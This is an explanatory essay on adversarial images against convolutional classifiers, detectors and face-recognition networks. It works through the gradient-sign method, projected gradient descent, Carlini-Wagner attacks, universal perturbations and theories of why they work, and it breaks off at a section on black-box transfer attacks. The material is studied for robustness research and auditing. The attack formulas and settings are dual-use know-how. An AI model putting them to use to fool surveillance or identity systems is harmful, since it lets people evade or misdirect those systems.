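# Adversarial Images, Convolutional Networks and the Limits of Black-Box Audits

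## How a convolutional network turns an image into a label

A convolutional network is a neural network that slides small learned filters across an image and combines their responses into an output, such as the label "stop sign" or a box drawn around a pedestrian. Companies and public bodies use these networks to sort photographs, inspect factory parts, find people and vehicles in video, and match faces. The networks can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still make errors that ordinary pictures never reveal. Someone can cause such errors by altering pixels by amounts too small to see, holding a printed pattern in front of the camera, or training the network to respond to a hidden trigger pattern. This creates a problem for auditors, who examine whether a system built by someone else meets a stated requirement, especially if they can only submit images and see the outputs. Both the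 errors and the audits are easier to understand with some knowledge of the network's arithmetic, which is mostly multiplication and addition.

### Pixels, filters and layers

A digital image is an array of numbers. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) write its size as C × H × W, where C is the number of colour channels, H the height and W the width. A 224 by 224 pixel image with red, green and blue channels therefore holds 150,528 numbers. Each usually starts as a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright), and software often rescales these to between 0 and 1.

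A filter is a small grid of weights. The computer lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. Then it moves the filter one pixel along and does the same again. Here is a filter F that responds to vertical edges, and a patch X of a grey image, dark on the left and bright on the right:

$$
F=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad
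X=\begin{pmatrix}10&10&10&200&200\\10&10&10&200&200\\10&10&10&200&200\end{pmatrix}
$$

At the far left, the filter covers only 10s. Each row contributes −10 + 0 + 10 = 0, so the response is 0. One pixel to the right, each row contributes −10 + 0 + 200 = 190, and the three rows add up to 570. The last position also gives 570. The output is the row (0, 570, 570), which is 0 where the patch is flat and large where the brightness jumps. It has three entries because a filter of width K fits into an image of width W in W − K + 1 places. *MicroQonv* (Facq, Ben-Ali and Sentieys, 2026) gives this formula for both height and width.

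In a modern network, training sets these weights. On a colour image, a 3-by-3 filter needs 27 weights, nine per channel, and a layer of 64 such filters needs 1,728. Connecting 64 units to every number in the 224-by-224 picture would require about 9.6 million weights. The filters need far fewer because they reuse the same weights at every position, which also means that an edge produces the same response wherever it lies.

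After the sum, each unit adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the non-linear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The next layer applies its own filters to the first layer's grids, so a response in the second layer depends on a 5-by-5 area of the original image, and responses in later layers depend on larger areas. Some layers move the filter two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height of the grid.

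Meaning in a late layer seems to lie in the layer as a whole, rather than in single units that each stand for one thing, such as a wheel or a beak. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, and then the images that most strongly activated a random mixture of units. The second set was as easy to interpret as the first. If so, someone who inspects a network for a planted behaviour can't count on finding it in one labelled part.

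### Logits, softmax and training

The last layer of a classifier, a model that gives a whole image one label from a fixed list, produces one raw score per label. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the labels are cat, dog and fox, and their logits are 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 100 to all three would change nothing. To change the label from cat to dog, someone has to close the gap of 2 between their logits. Softmax always divides the full 100 per cent among the available labels, so a photograph of a teapot is still labelled cat, dog or fox, possibly with a high probability.

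Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. In the example the loss is 0.17 if the animal really is a cat and 2.17 if it is a dog. A method called backpropagation then works from the last layer to the first and calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

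$$W \leftarrow W-\eta\, G_W$$

Here G is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this over batches of labelled images. Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025) point out in *A decade of adversarial examples* that the procedure isn't guaranteed to reach the best possible weights, though it works well in practice. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the training images, in the hope that the network will also be accurate on new images of the same general kind. It doesn't directly control the output on images of a different kind, including training images that someone has deliberately changed by a tiny amount.

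The backward pass computes a gradient for each layer's input as well as for its weights. The first layer's input is the image, so the gradient for that input measures how changing each pixel affects the loss. Attackers can use this gradient to alter the image, much as the developer uses the weight gradients to adjust the weights.

### Classifiers, detectors and face-recognition networks

A classifier can fail only by giving the wrong label, so researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended error.

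A detector finds objects in an image, draws a box round each and labels it. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, trace the design from early two-stage systems, which first proposed regions and then classified each one, to one-stage systems, which predict boxes and labels across the image in a single pass. One-stage prediction tends to produce several overlapping boxes for the same object, so most convolutional detectors need a clean-up step that keeps the best-scoring box and deletes its near-duplicates. YOLO26, a detector family released in January 2026, is trained to work without this step.

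A detector can miss an object, invent one, put the box in the wrong place or attach the wrong label. Guo and colleagues list separate measures for several of these errors, such as the share of objects that disappear from the output. Disappearance is especially troublesome in surveillance and driving because it leaves the operator no doubtful detection to check. It is also harder to cause than a classifier's mistake, because the attacker has to defeat the classification in many candidate boxes of different sizes, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes.

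Face-recognition networks work differently because most of the people they must recognise are not in the training data. The network's useful output is a vector, or list of numbers, and training pushes vectors of the same person together and vectors of different people apart. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes two phases. At enrolment, the system stores a vector for each known person. At recognition, it computes a vector for the new face and compares it with one stored vector to confirm a claimed identity (verification), or with many to find out who someone is (identification).

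*UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face-recognition benchmark, gives a typical set-up. A 50-layer convolutional network called ResNet-50 takes a face cropped to 112 by 112 pixels and returns 512 numbers. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The system then needs a threshold score above which it reports a match. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for city surveillance, sets it at 0.35, which corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees. Raising the threshold reduces false matches with other people but increases failures to match the right person. How well a threshold works depends heavily on image quality. The scores of same-person and different-person pairs hardly overlapped on the clear frontal faces in *UFPR-PEs*, but they overlapped heavily on faces that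 were partly covered, in profile or low in resolution. Because the threshold is set outside the network, an auditor who has every weight but not the threshold cannot tell who would be flagged.

### Where convolutional networks are still in use

Since about 2021, the vision transformer has been a serious alternative to convolutional networks. It cuts the image into square patches and uses an operation called self-attention, in which every patch can influence every other from the first layer on. The computation this requires grows with the square of the number of patches, a problem that *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) highlights for edge devices, the small computers inside or near a camera. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches has 196 patches and 38,416 pairs to compare. Doubling the image's width and height multiplies the number of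 pairs by 16.

Where computing power is plentiful, transformers have largely taken over. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 70 image encoders, the component that converts a picture into something a language model can use. Only one was a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, and transformers took all the top ranks. Transformers are now used for real-time detection too. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) built a transformer-based detector that scored above 60 points of average precision on COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs. They believe it is the first real-time detector to do so. The largest YOLO26 model scores 57.5.

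*On Hardware-Aware Design and Optimization of Edge Intelligence* (2026) finds that most research on edge devices still centres on convolutional models. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes both convolutional detectors and transformers as common on these small devices, the former because they are fast and use few resources, and the latter because they are accurate on large datasets, though weaker when training data is scarce. Jocher and colleagues, who work for the company that makes YOLO26, call the YOLO family the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. They attribute this partly to its use of standard convolution operations, which run on almost any chip. The two families increasingly overlap, however. Facq and colleagues call YOLO26 fully convolutional, but "mostly convolutional" is fairer, because *MambaPSA* (2026) describes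 a self-attention block at the end of YOLO26's main feature-extracting stack.

Specialised fields still use convolution too. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) describes it as a strong and widely adopted baseline in factory inspection, where the task is often to locate small defects precisely. In *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026), a ConvNeXt with 198 million weights got a better overlap score (0.85) than a transformer with 840 million (0.83) when spotting changes between satellite images. In face recognition, Kim and colleagues see "no single definitively best architecture". On the same consumer graphics card, a 50-layer convolutional network processed more than 1,400 faces a second, and a mid-sized transformer processed about 640.

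A camera with a cheap chip is likely to run a mostly convolutional model, while a chatbot that accepts photographs probably runs a transformer. The evidence about installed cameras is indirect because it comes from research papers and one manufacturer's account of its own product, not from a count of devices.

### How a pattern reaches the model, and how to measure it

An attacker can use a pattern to mislead any of these systems in three ways, which require very different kinds of access. In the first, the attacker changes pixel values after the camera has captured the image, which requires access to the file or the data stream. In the second, the attacker puts a physical object into the scene, such as a printed sticker or a patterned sweatshirt, without touching the computer. The pattern then has to work despite distance, angle, lighting and distortion by the camera. In the third, the attacker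 tampers with the training data or the model before the system is in use, so that a chosen pattern, called the trigger, later causes a chosen error. NIST also classifies attacks by aim. A targeted attack seeks one particular wrong answer, such as a match with a named employee, while an untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer.

An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the route of attack. White-box access means access to the model's weights, internal activations and gradients, while black-box access means only being able to submit inputs and see outputs. NIST's definition of white-box access also includes knowledge of the training data, and it recognizes a range of grey-box cases in between, such as knowing a model's design but not its weights. Auditors' access varies in the same way and is often black-box.

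For altered pixels there is also the question of how big the change is. Write the perturbation, the change added to the image, as δ, with one entry for each number in the array. Two measures dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

The first measure is the largest change to any pixel value, and the second is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The two can rank the same changes in opposite order. On the 0-to-1 scale, shifting all 150,528 numbers of a 224-by-224 picture by 4/255 gives a largest change of only 0.016 but a Euclidean length of about 6.1, while turning one number from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both measures. A claim that a model withstands "small" changes therefore means little without a measure and a limit. Guo and colleagues show a bird that a convolutional classifier labels "robin" with 98 per cent confidence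 but mislabels after changes within a limit of 4/255.

Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in December 2013 and named such images adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by Euclidean length, that would produce a chosen wrong label, and got AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, to label a range of unrelated photographs "ostrich". When random noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, about half were still classified correctly, but calculated perturbations roughly a sixteenth as strong caused all of them to be misclassified. The altered digits also misled other networks, at rates from 2 to 87 per cent depending on the pair of networks, so the weakness was not specific to one set of weights.

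## How a small change to the pixels changes the label

The calculated changes in Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiment caused more errors than much stronger random noise because a network's layers compute weighted sums with many terms. A change that pushes every term in the same direction shifts the sum much more than an equally large change that pushes half the terms up and half down.

### One step along the gradient

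The simplest case is a model with no layers at all, which gives an image x a single score, the weighted sum w·x. Suppose an attacker may raise or lower each pixel value by at most ε. The perturbation δ then changes the score by w·δ, and each term of that sum is as large as it can be when δ has size ε and the same sign as the weight. The best perturbation is therefore ε·sign(w), and its effect is

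$$w\cdot\big(\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big)=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

A 224-by-224 colour picture contains 150,528 numbers. If every weight has size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and ε is 2/255 (two grey levels out of 255), each pixel value contributes only 0.0000078 to the change in the score. Together they contribute about 1.18 when the sign of each pixel change matches the sign of its weight. If the attacker chooses the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.003. The first change is about 388 times the second, which is the square root of 150,528, because n aligned terms add up in proportion to n while n random ones add up in proportion to √n.

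In the cat, dog and fox example, the cat logit was 2 higher than the dog logit. If w·x stands for the dog logit minus the cat logit, an aligned change of two grey levels closes more than half of that gap, and an aligned change of four reverses it. A random change of four grey levels would change the gap by only about 0.006. The same arithmetic gives roughly the right order of magnitude for the digits. They have 784 pixels, so an aligned change should be about 28 times as effective as random noise of the same strength.

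A real network is not a single weighted sum, but over short distances it behaves enough like one for the trick to work. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced w with the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which the backward pass supplies:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, where y is the correct label and L is the loss. It keeps only the sign of each gradient entry because the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so every value can change by the full amount allowed. To get a chosen wrong label t, the attacker computes the loss for t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes. Either way, the attacker needs only one backward pass, but computing it requires white-box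 access.

For a model that is exactly linear up to its last step, the method gives the most damaging change the limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Altering the images with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99 per cent. That change, a quarter of the brightness range, is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On all ten digits, a deeper network got 89.4 per cent of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a convolutional network got 87 per cent wrong at ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values.

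The best-known adversarial example comes from the same paper. GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier from 2014, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After one step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the images. People could see no difference. The change was too small to store in a standard 8-bit PNG file, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out, so the altered panda existed only as numbers inside the computer. The example is now mainly of historical interest, and researchers usually work with limits of whole grey levels, such as 2/255 or 8/255, which an image file can store.

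### Many small steps, and other goals

A single long step can work poorly because the gradient at the original image describes the network near that image and may be inaccurate farther away. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports figures consistent with this. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate under the fast gradient sign method stayed between 63 and 69 per cent as ε increased sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 grey levels.

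Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside. For a limit on the largest change, the projection moves any pixel value that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 1, to the nearest allowed value. For a limit on Euclidean length, it scales down the whole perturbation until its length is within the limit. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) used typical settings for CIFAR-10: a limit of 8/255, ten steps and a step size of 2/255. A pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches its limit after four steps, and the projection cancels the fifth.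 Another may reverse direction halfway through because the gradient changes sign. With these settings, Nakkiran's attacks on ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, produced the chosen wrong label 99.6 per cent of the time.

Both of these methods fix the size of the change and then do as much damage as possible. An attacker can also turn the problem round and look for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, as Szegedy and colleagues did. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) made this approach much more effective. In its usual form, for Euclidean length, the attack minimises

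$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}z_i(x+\delta)-z_t(x+\delta),\;-\kappa\Big)$$

where z stands for the logits and t for the wrong label the attacker wants. The first term penalises large changes. The second measures how far label t still is from winning. If the attacker wants "dog" in the cat, dog and fox example, it starts at 2 and reaches zero when dog draws level with cat. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and κ lets the attacker demand a clear win instead of a narrow one.

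Using logits instead of probabilities matters when a network is extremely confident. If the correct label's logit is 200 higher than any other, every other probability rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so does the gradient of the usual loss. An attacker then can't use that gradient to find a change to the image, even though a small one might flip the label. The gap between logits still has a usable gradient. Defensive distillation had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner's three attacks, each using a different measure of the change's size, succeeded against it every time.

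An attacker may also want one perturbation that works on many images. In the linear model this comes for free. The best perturbation, ε·sign(w), doesn't depend on the image at all, so the same pattern raises the score of every picture by the same amount. In a deep network the gradient varies from picture to picture, and the attacker has to look for a compromise that raises the average loss over a whole set of images:

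$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}L(x_k+\delta,\,y_k)$$

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that can change the labels of many different images when added to them. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason to expect such patterns in deep networks. In their experiments, the direction of the change mattered more than the exact image it was added to, so perturbations carried over from one clean image to another. Someone with such a pattern can add it to every frame of a video without computing a new gradient for each.

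### Is high dimension enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too close to linear. Before their paper, the usual guess was that the networks were too irregular, with small pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones. Designers choose near-linear components because they are easy to train, but these components also let many tiny, aligned changes to the pixels add up to a large change in the output.

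"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives several pieces of evidence for its linear explanation besides the success of a linear attack. As ε increased along the gradient's sign, the logits changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong label persisted over a wide range, which would not happen if adversarial images lay in scattered pockets. Combining twelve separately trained networks hardly helped, since the group still misclassified 91.1 per cent of images altered to fool all of it. A very different sort of model, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point, got 55.4 per cent of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent.

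The advantage of an aligned change over a random one doesn't depend on holding the weights at 0.001 however many pixels there are, as the worked example above does. If the whole weight vector instead has length 1, each weight is about 0.0026 at this picture size. An aligned change of 2/255 then moves the score by ε√n, or about 3, while a random change typically moves it by 0.008. The aligned change still has 388 times the effect, and that factor still grows with the size of the picture.

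A more serious problem is that the difference between the classes can also grow with the number of pixels. Nakkiran built a data set of pictures the size of CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 numbers each, that are either all black or all white, plus a little noise. With black at −1 and white at +1, a linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every value. The high dimension doesn't make it vulnerable, because the two classes differ at every pixel and those differences also add up. Nakkiran then gave 10 per cent of the pictures the wrong label and trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of them until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost any test picture. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

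The linear account explains well why an attacker who has the gradient can use it so easily, but whether the network has a dangerous gradient depends on what its weights respond to.

### A theorem about random convolutional networks

Researchers can separate the effect of a network's design from the effect of training by studying networks with random weights. Even a single random weighted sum can be brought to zero by a small change to the image. Let w be a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions. The score w·x is typically about ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the image, because a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to any particular image. The gradient is w itself, with length 1, so a move of about ‖x‖/√d against it brings the score to zero. For a 224-by-224 picture with every value at 0.5, the image's length is 194 and the required move is only 0.5, or about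 a third of one grey level per value when spread evenly over the picture.

Proving something similar for networks with layers took several years, and most of the results concern fully connected networks, where each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step of about this length suffices in two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the one-step result to deeper networks. It also points out that a popular geometric argument explains why adversarial examples are common but not why a single gradient step finds them. The argument is that in high dimensions, almost every point lies close to the boundary of any region that takes up a fair share of the space.

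In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel published the corresponding result for convolutional networks in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They considered a network that assigns one of two labels according to the sign of its output H(x). If an image x with values between −1 and 1 is fixed before the weights are drawn at random, then with probability at least 95 per cent, one gradient step whose length is bounded by a constant flips the sign. When most of the image's values aren't close to zero, ‖x‖ is of order √d, so the bound is of order ‖x‖/√d. This is the best possible bound up to a constant factor, since the random weighted sum already requires a move of that size.

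The core of the proof is short. With high probability, three things hold for some constants a and C:

- The output at the image is not large: |H(x)| ≤ a.
- The gradient there is not small: its length is at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Along a path of length 2a/C, the gradient's length therefore never falls below 2C/3. Following it downhill from a positive output lowers the output by at least

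$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}>a$$

and the sign flips. The same works uphill from a negative output. This version follows the gradient continuously, and the full proof adds a more technical argument for a single step. Much of the difficulty lies in showing that the gradient doesn't change too quickly. To do that, Daniely and Mehalel used a Fourier decomposition to break each convolution into many small independent parts, and showed that none of them stretches its input by more than a constant factor.

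The theorem requires a constant number of layers and a smooth activation function. This excludes the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, although Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold there too but haven't proved it. The number of channels can't grow too much from one layer to the next, which fits poorly with networks whose first layer goes from three channels to 64. Every layer, including the input, also needs a number of channels at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of pixel positions. Ordinary photographs fit this condition poorly because they have three colour channels however many pixels they contain.

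The theorem shows that convolution alone doesn't protect a network against small changes to the pixels, and that adversarial examples can arise without bad data or overfitting. Training usually starts from random weights much like those in the theorem, so it usually starts from a vulnerable network. But an untrained network hasn't learned to classify images, so a flipped sign in its output is a change rather than a mistake. The theorem also doesn't cover the weights that training produces, which could make the network more or less vulnerable.

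In principle, networks could probably resist these changes much better. Trusov and colleagues point out that people aren't fooled by them, so a function that labels the altered images correctly must exist, and a large enough network could approximate it. But training doesn't find it. *Feature Averaging* (2024) studies a setting where training fails in this way even though robust networks exist. There, gradient descent tends to give each unit a weighted average of several useful features. This is enough to classify clean images, but it merges local, fairly robust features into a single one that a small change can disrupt. An explanation of why trained networks are vulnerable therefore has to include what they learn.

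### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

The most influential explanation of this sort is that the network has learned something real. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the limit:

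$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Suppose an attacker can shift each of two features by 0.1. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so it still separates them after the shift. The second averages 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, so the same shift reverses which animal it indicates on average. Both features help classify ordinary photographs, so standard training rewards a network for using both, even if one is a tail or a pair of ears and the other is a faint texture.

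To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looked wrong to a person. They started with a standard classifier and the CIFAR-10 training images. For each image, they picked a target label, used gradient steps to find a small perturbation that made the classifier output that label, and stored the altered image under the target label. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on only these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

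They chose the target labels in two ways. With random targets, a picture's visible content carried almost no information about its new label. With fixed targets, all pictures from the same original category got the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible content would lead to wrong answers on the test.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Accuracy on an ImageNet subset |
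|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network reached 43.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10 per cent, even though the visible content of its training images was misleading. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target category. In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built images that kept mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggests that robustness depends on the data as well as the training method.

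Three of the replies published in the journal *Distill* bear directly on the relabelling experiment. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations had added faint traces of robust features. A linear model that used only ten robust features, trained on the random-target images, scored 23.5 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test. Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88 per cent, but that figure appears to be for the ImageNet subset. The leak looks larger against the CIFAR-10 total of 63.3 per cent. The same model trained on the fixed-target images scored 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so the fixed-target result is more reliable.

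Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images haven't been perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1 per cent test accuracy, ran it on the 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with its wrong labels attached. A new network trained only on these images scored 49.7 per cent on the real test set. Wallace attributes this to the labels carrying information about the network that produced them, so that the new network partly copies the old one.

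The original team accepted most of this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They replied that if the new network is copying features from the old one, those features still have to be useful on real photographs, or the new network would do badly on the test. That seems logically right to me, but it leaves open how many adversarial examples work this way.

Nakkiran's reply gives part of an answer. Nakkiran changed the attack so that each step pushed the target network towards the wrong label while keeping ten other networks, trained separately on the same task, on the right one. The resulting images still fooled the target 98.6 per cent of the time, but they fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, against 52.1 per cent for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with these images, the network trained on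 them scored 2.5 per cent on the true labels and 75.9 per cent on the shifted ones, so it had learned the visible content and nothing useful from the perturbations. Even a network trained on ordinary PGD images under the same limit scored only 23.7 per cent on the true labels and 40.4 per cent on the shifted ones.

The same network therefore has some adversarial examples that exploit patterns that really do predict the label and others that exploit quirks of its particular weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the second kind "adversarial bugs" and argues for treating them separately. Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to deny that bugs exist, only to argue that fixing them won't be enough, and the fixed-target experiment supports that argument. The experiment also suggests that making a network robust will often reduce its accuracy somewhat, since a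 network that ignores fragile patterns loses information that helps on ordinary photographs. But Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but standard training doesn't find it.

### More features than dimensions

The feature account doesn't say what happens inside the network. Since 2025, several papers have tried to fill this in with superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with two dimensions can hold two features at right angles, and changing one leaves the other alone. With three features in the same two dimensions, at least some of them must overlap. If each feature i has a direction v of length 1 and a strength a, then reading off feature j gives

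$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

where h is the layer's output. The sum on the right is interference. On ordinary images few features are active at once, so it stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, in a combination that no natural image produces, and make the interference add up. This is the linear argument again, with features in place of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. In toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units, making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. On ResNet-18 they could test only the effect of this training, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition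 in a real network. They couldn't measure superposition directly either, so they measured how well a separate model, a sparse autoencoder, could reconstruct the network's activations from a small number of features. The reconstructions were better for the more robust networks. This fits the theory, though something other than superposition might make activations easier to reconstruct.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the most effective perturbation for a given arrangement of features. In their toy task the label is whichever class has the most evidence in the input, so they could recompute the true label after every attack and confirm that the network's answer was wrong. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the predicted ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, compared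 with about zero for random directions. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

Stevinson and colleagues' results on images are weaker. They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output and checked whether the overlap between classes predicted how an attack would change the logits of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten, which accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation. A strong penalty on large weights could raise the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer, because it compressed the network's representation to about six effective dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. Superposition may matter more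 where classes greatly outnumber dimensions, as in ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 numbers.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) connects this work to Ilyas and colleagues' account. It proposes that training against attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features, so fewer features share the same space and they interfere less. If this is right, the two explanations describe the same process, one in terms of the data and the other in terms of the network's interior. On a synthetic data set where the researchers had chosen which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. Nobody can run the same check on photographs, because there is no list of their features to compare with.

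### How much of image space a label occupies

The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the feature account as gradient descent being "too smart", and also presents evidence that gradient descent is "dumb" in ways that high-dimensional geometry makes worse. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, March 2026) tests a geometric explanation directly. It examines the size of the set of images that a network confidently gives a particular label, including images that look like nothing to a person. If that set fills nearly the whole space of possible images, every image lies close to it, and a small change can move the image into the set.

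To sample the set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the chosen label more than 90 per cent probability. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples filled. One of their measures is the participation ratio:

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If the variation is equal along k directions and zero along the rest, the ratio is k. The ratio was about 10 for natural CIFAR-10 images of one category. It was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the images that a standard convolutional network confidently assigned to one category. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

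Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and these sets were further from a random starting image. Even in the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250, far above the figure for natural images. But in a network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, some samples for the lowest-dimensional categories had begun to look like a horse, a dog or a deer, while in the standard network they all looked like noise.

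The correlation is clear, but it's weaker evidence for the explanation than it may seem. Every sample starts as independent noise, which fills every dimension. If a network needs only a small change to reach 90 per cent, the finished samples are still mostly the original noise, and their measured dimension will be high for that reason alone. The measurement therefore partly reflects how little change the network needs, which is what it is supposed to explain. In a control experiment that supports this concern, Salvatore and colleagues ran the procedure on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, using both descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and a string of random letters. The dimension was above 135,000 in both cases, with no statistically detectable difference.

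## Attacks that use only the model's answers

Gradient attacks need the model's weights, which people outside the organisation that runs the model rarely have. An outsider can instead use a different model's gradient to alter an image, which may also mislead the target. If the target answers queries, the outsider can also send it many slightly different images and work out from its answers which changes mislead it.

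### Borrowing another model's gradient

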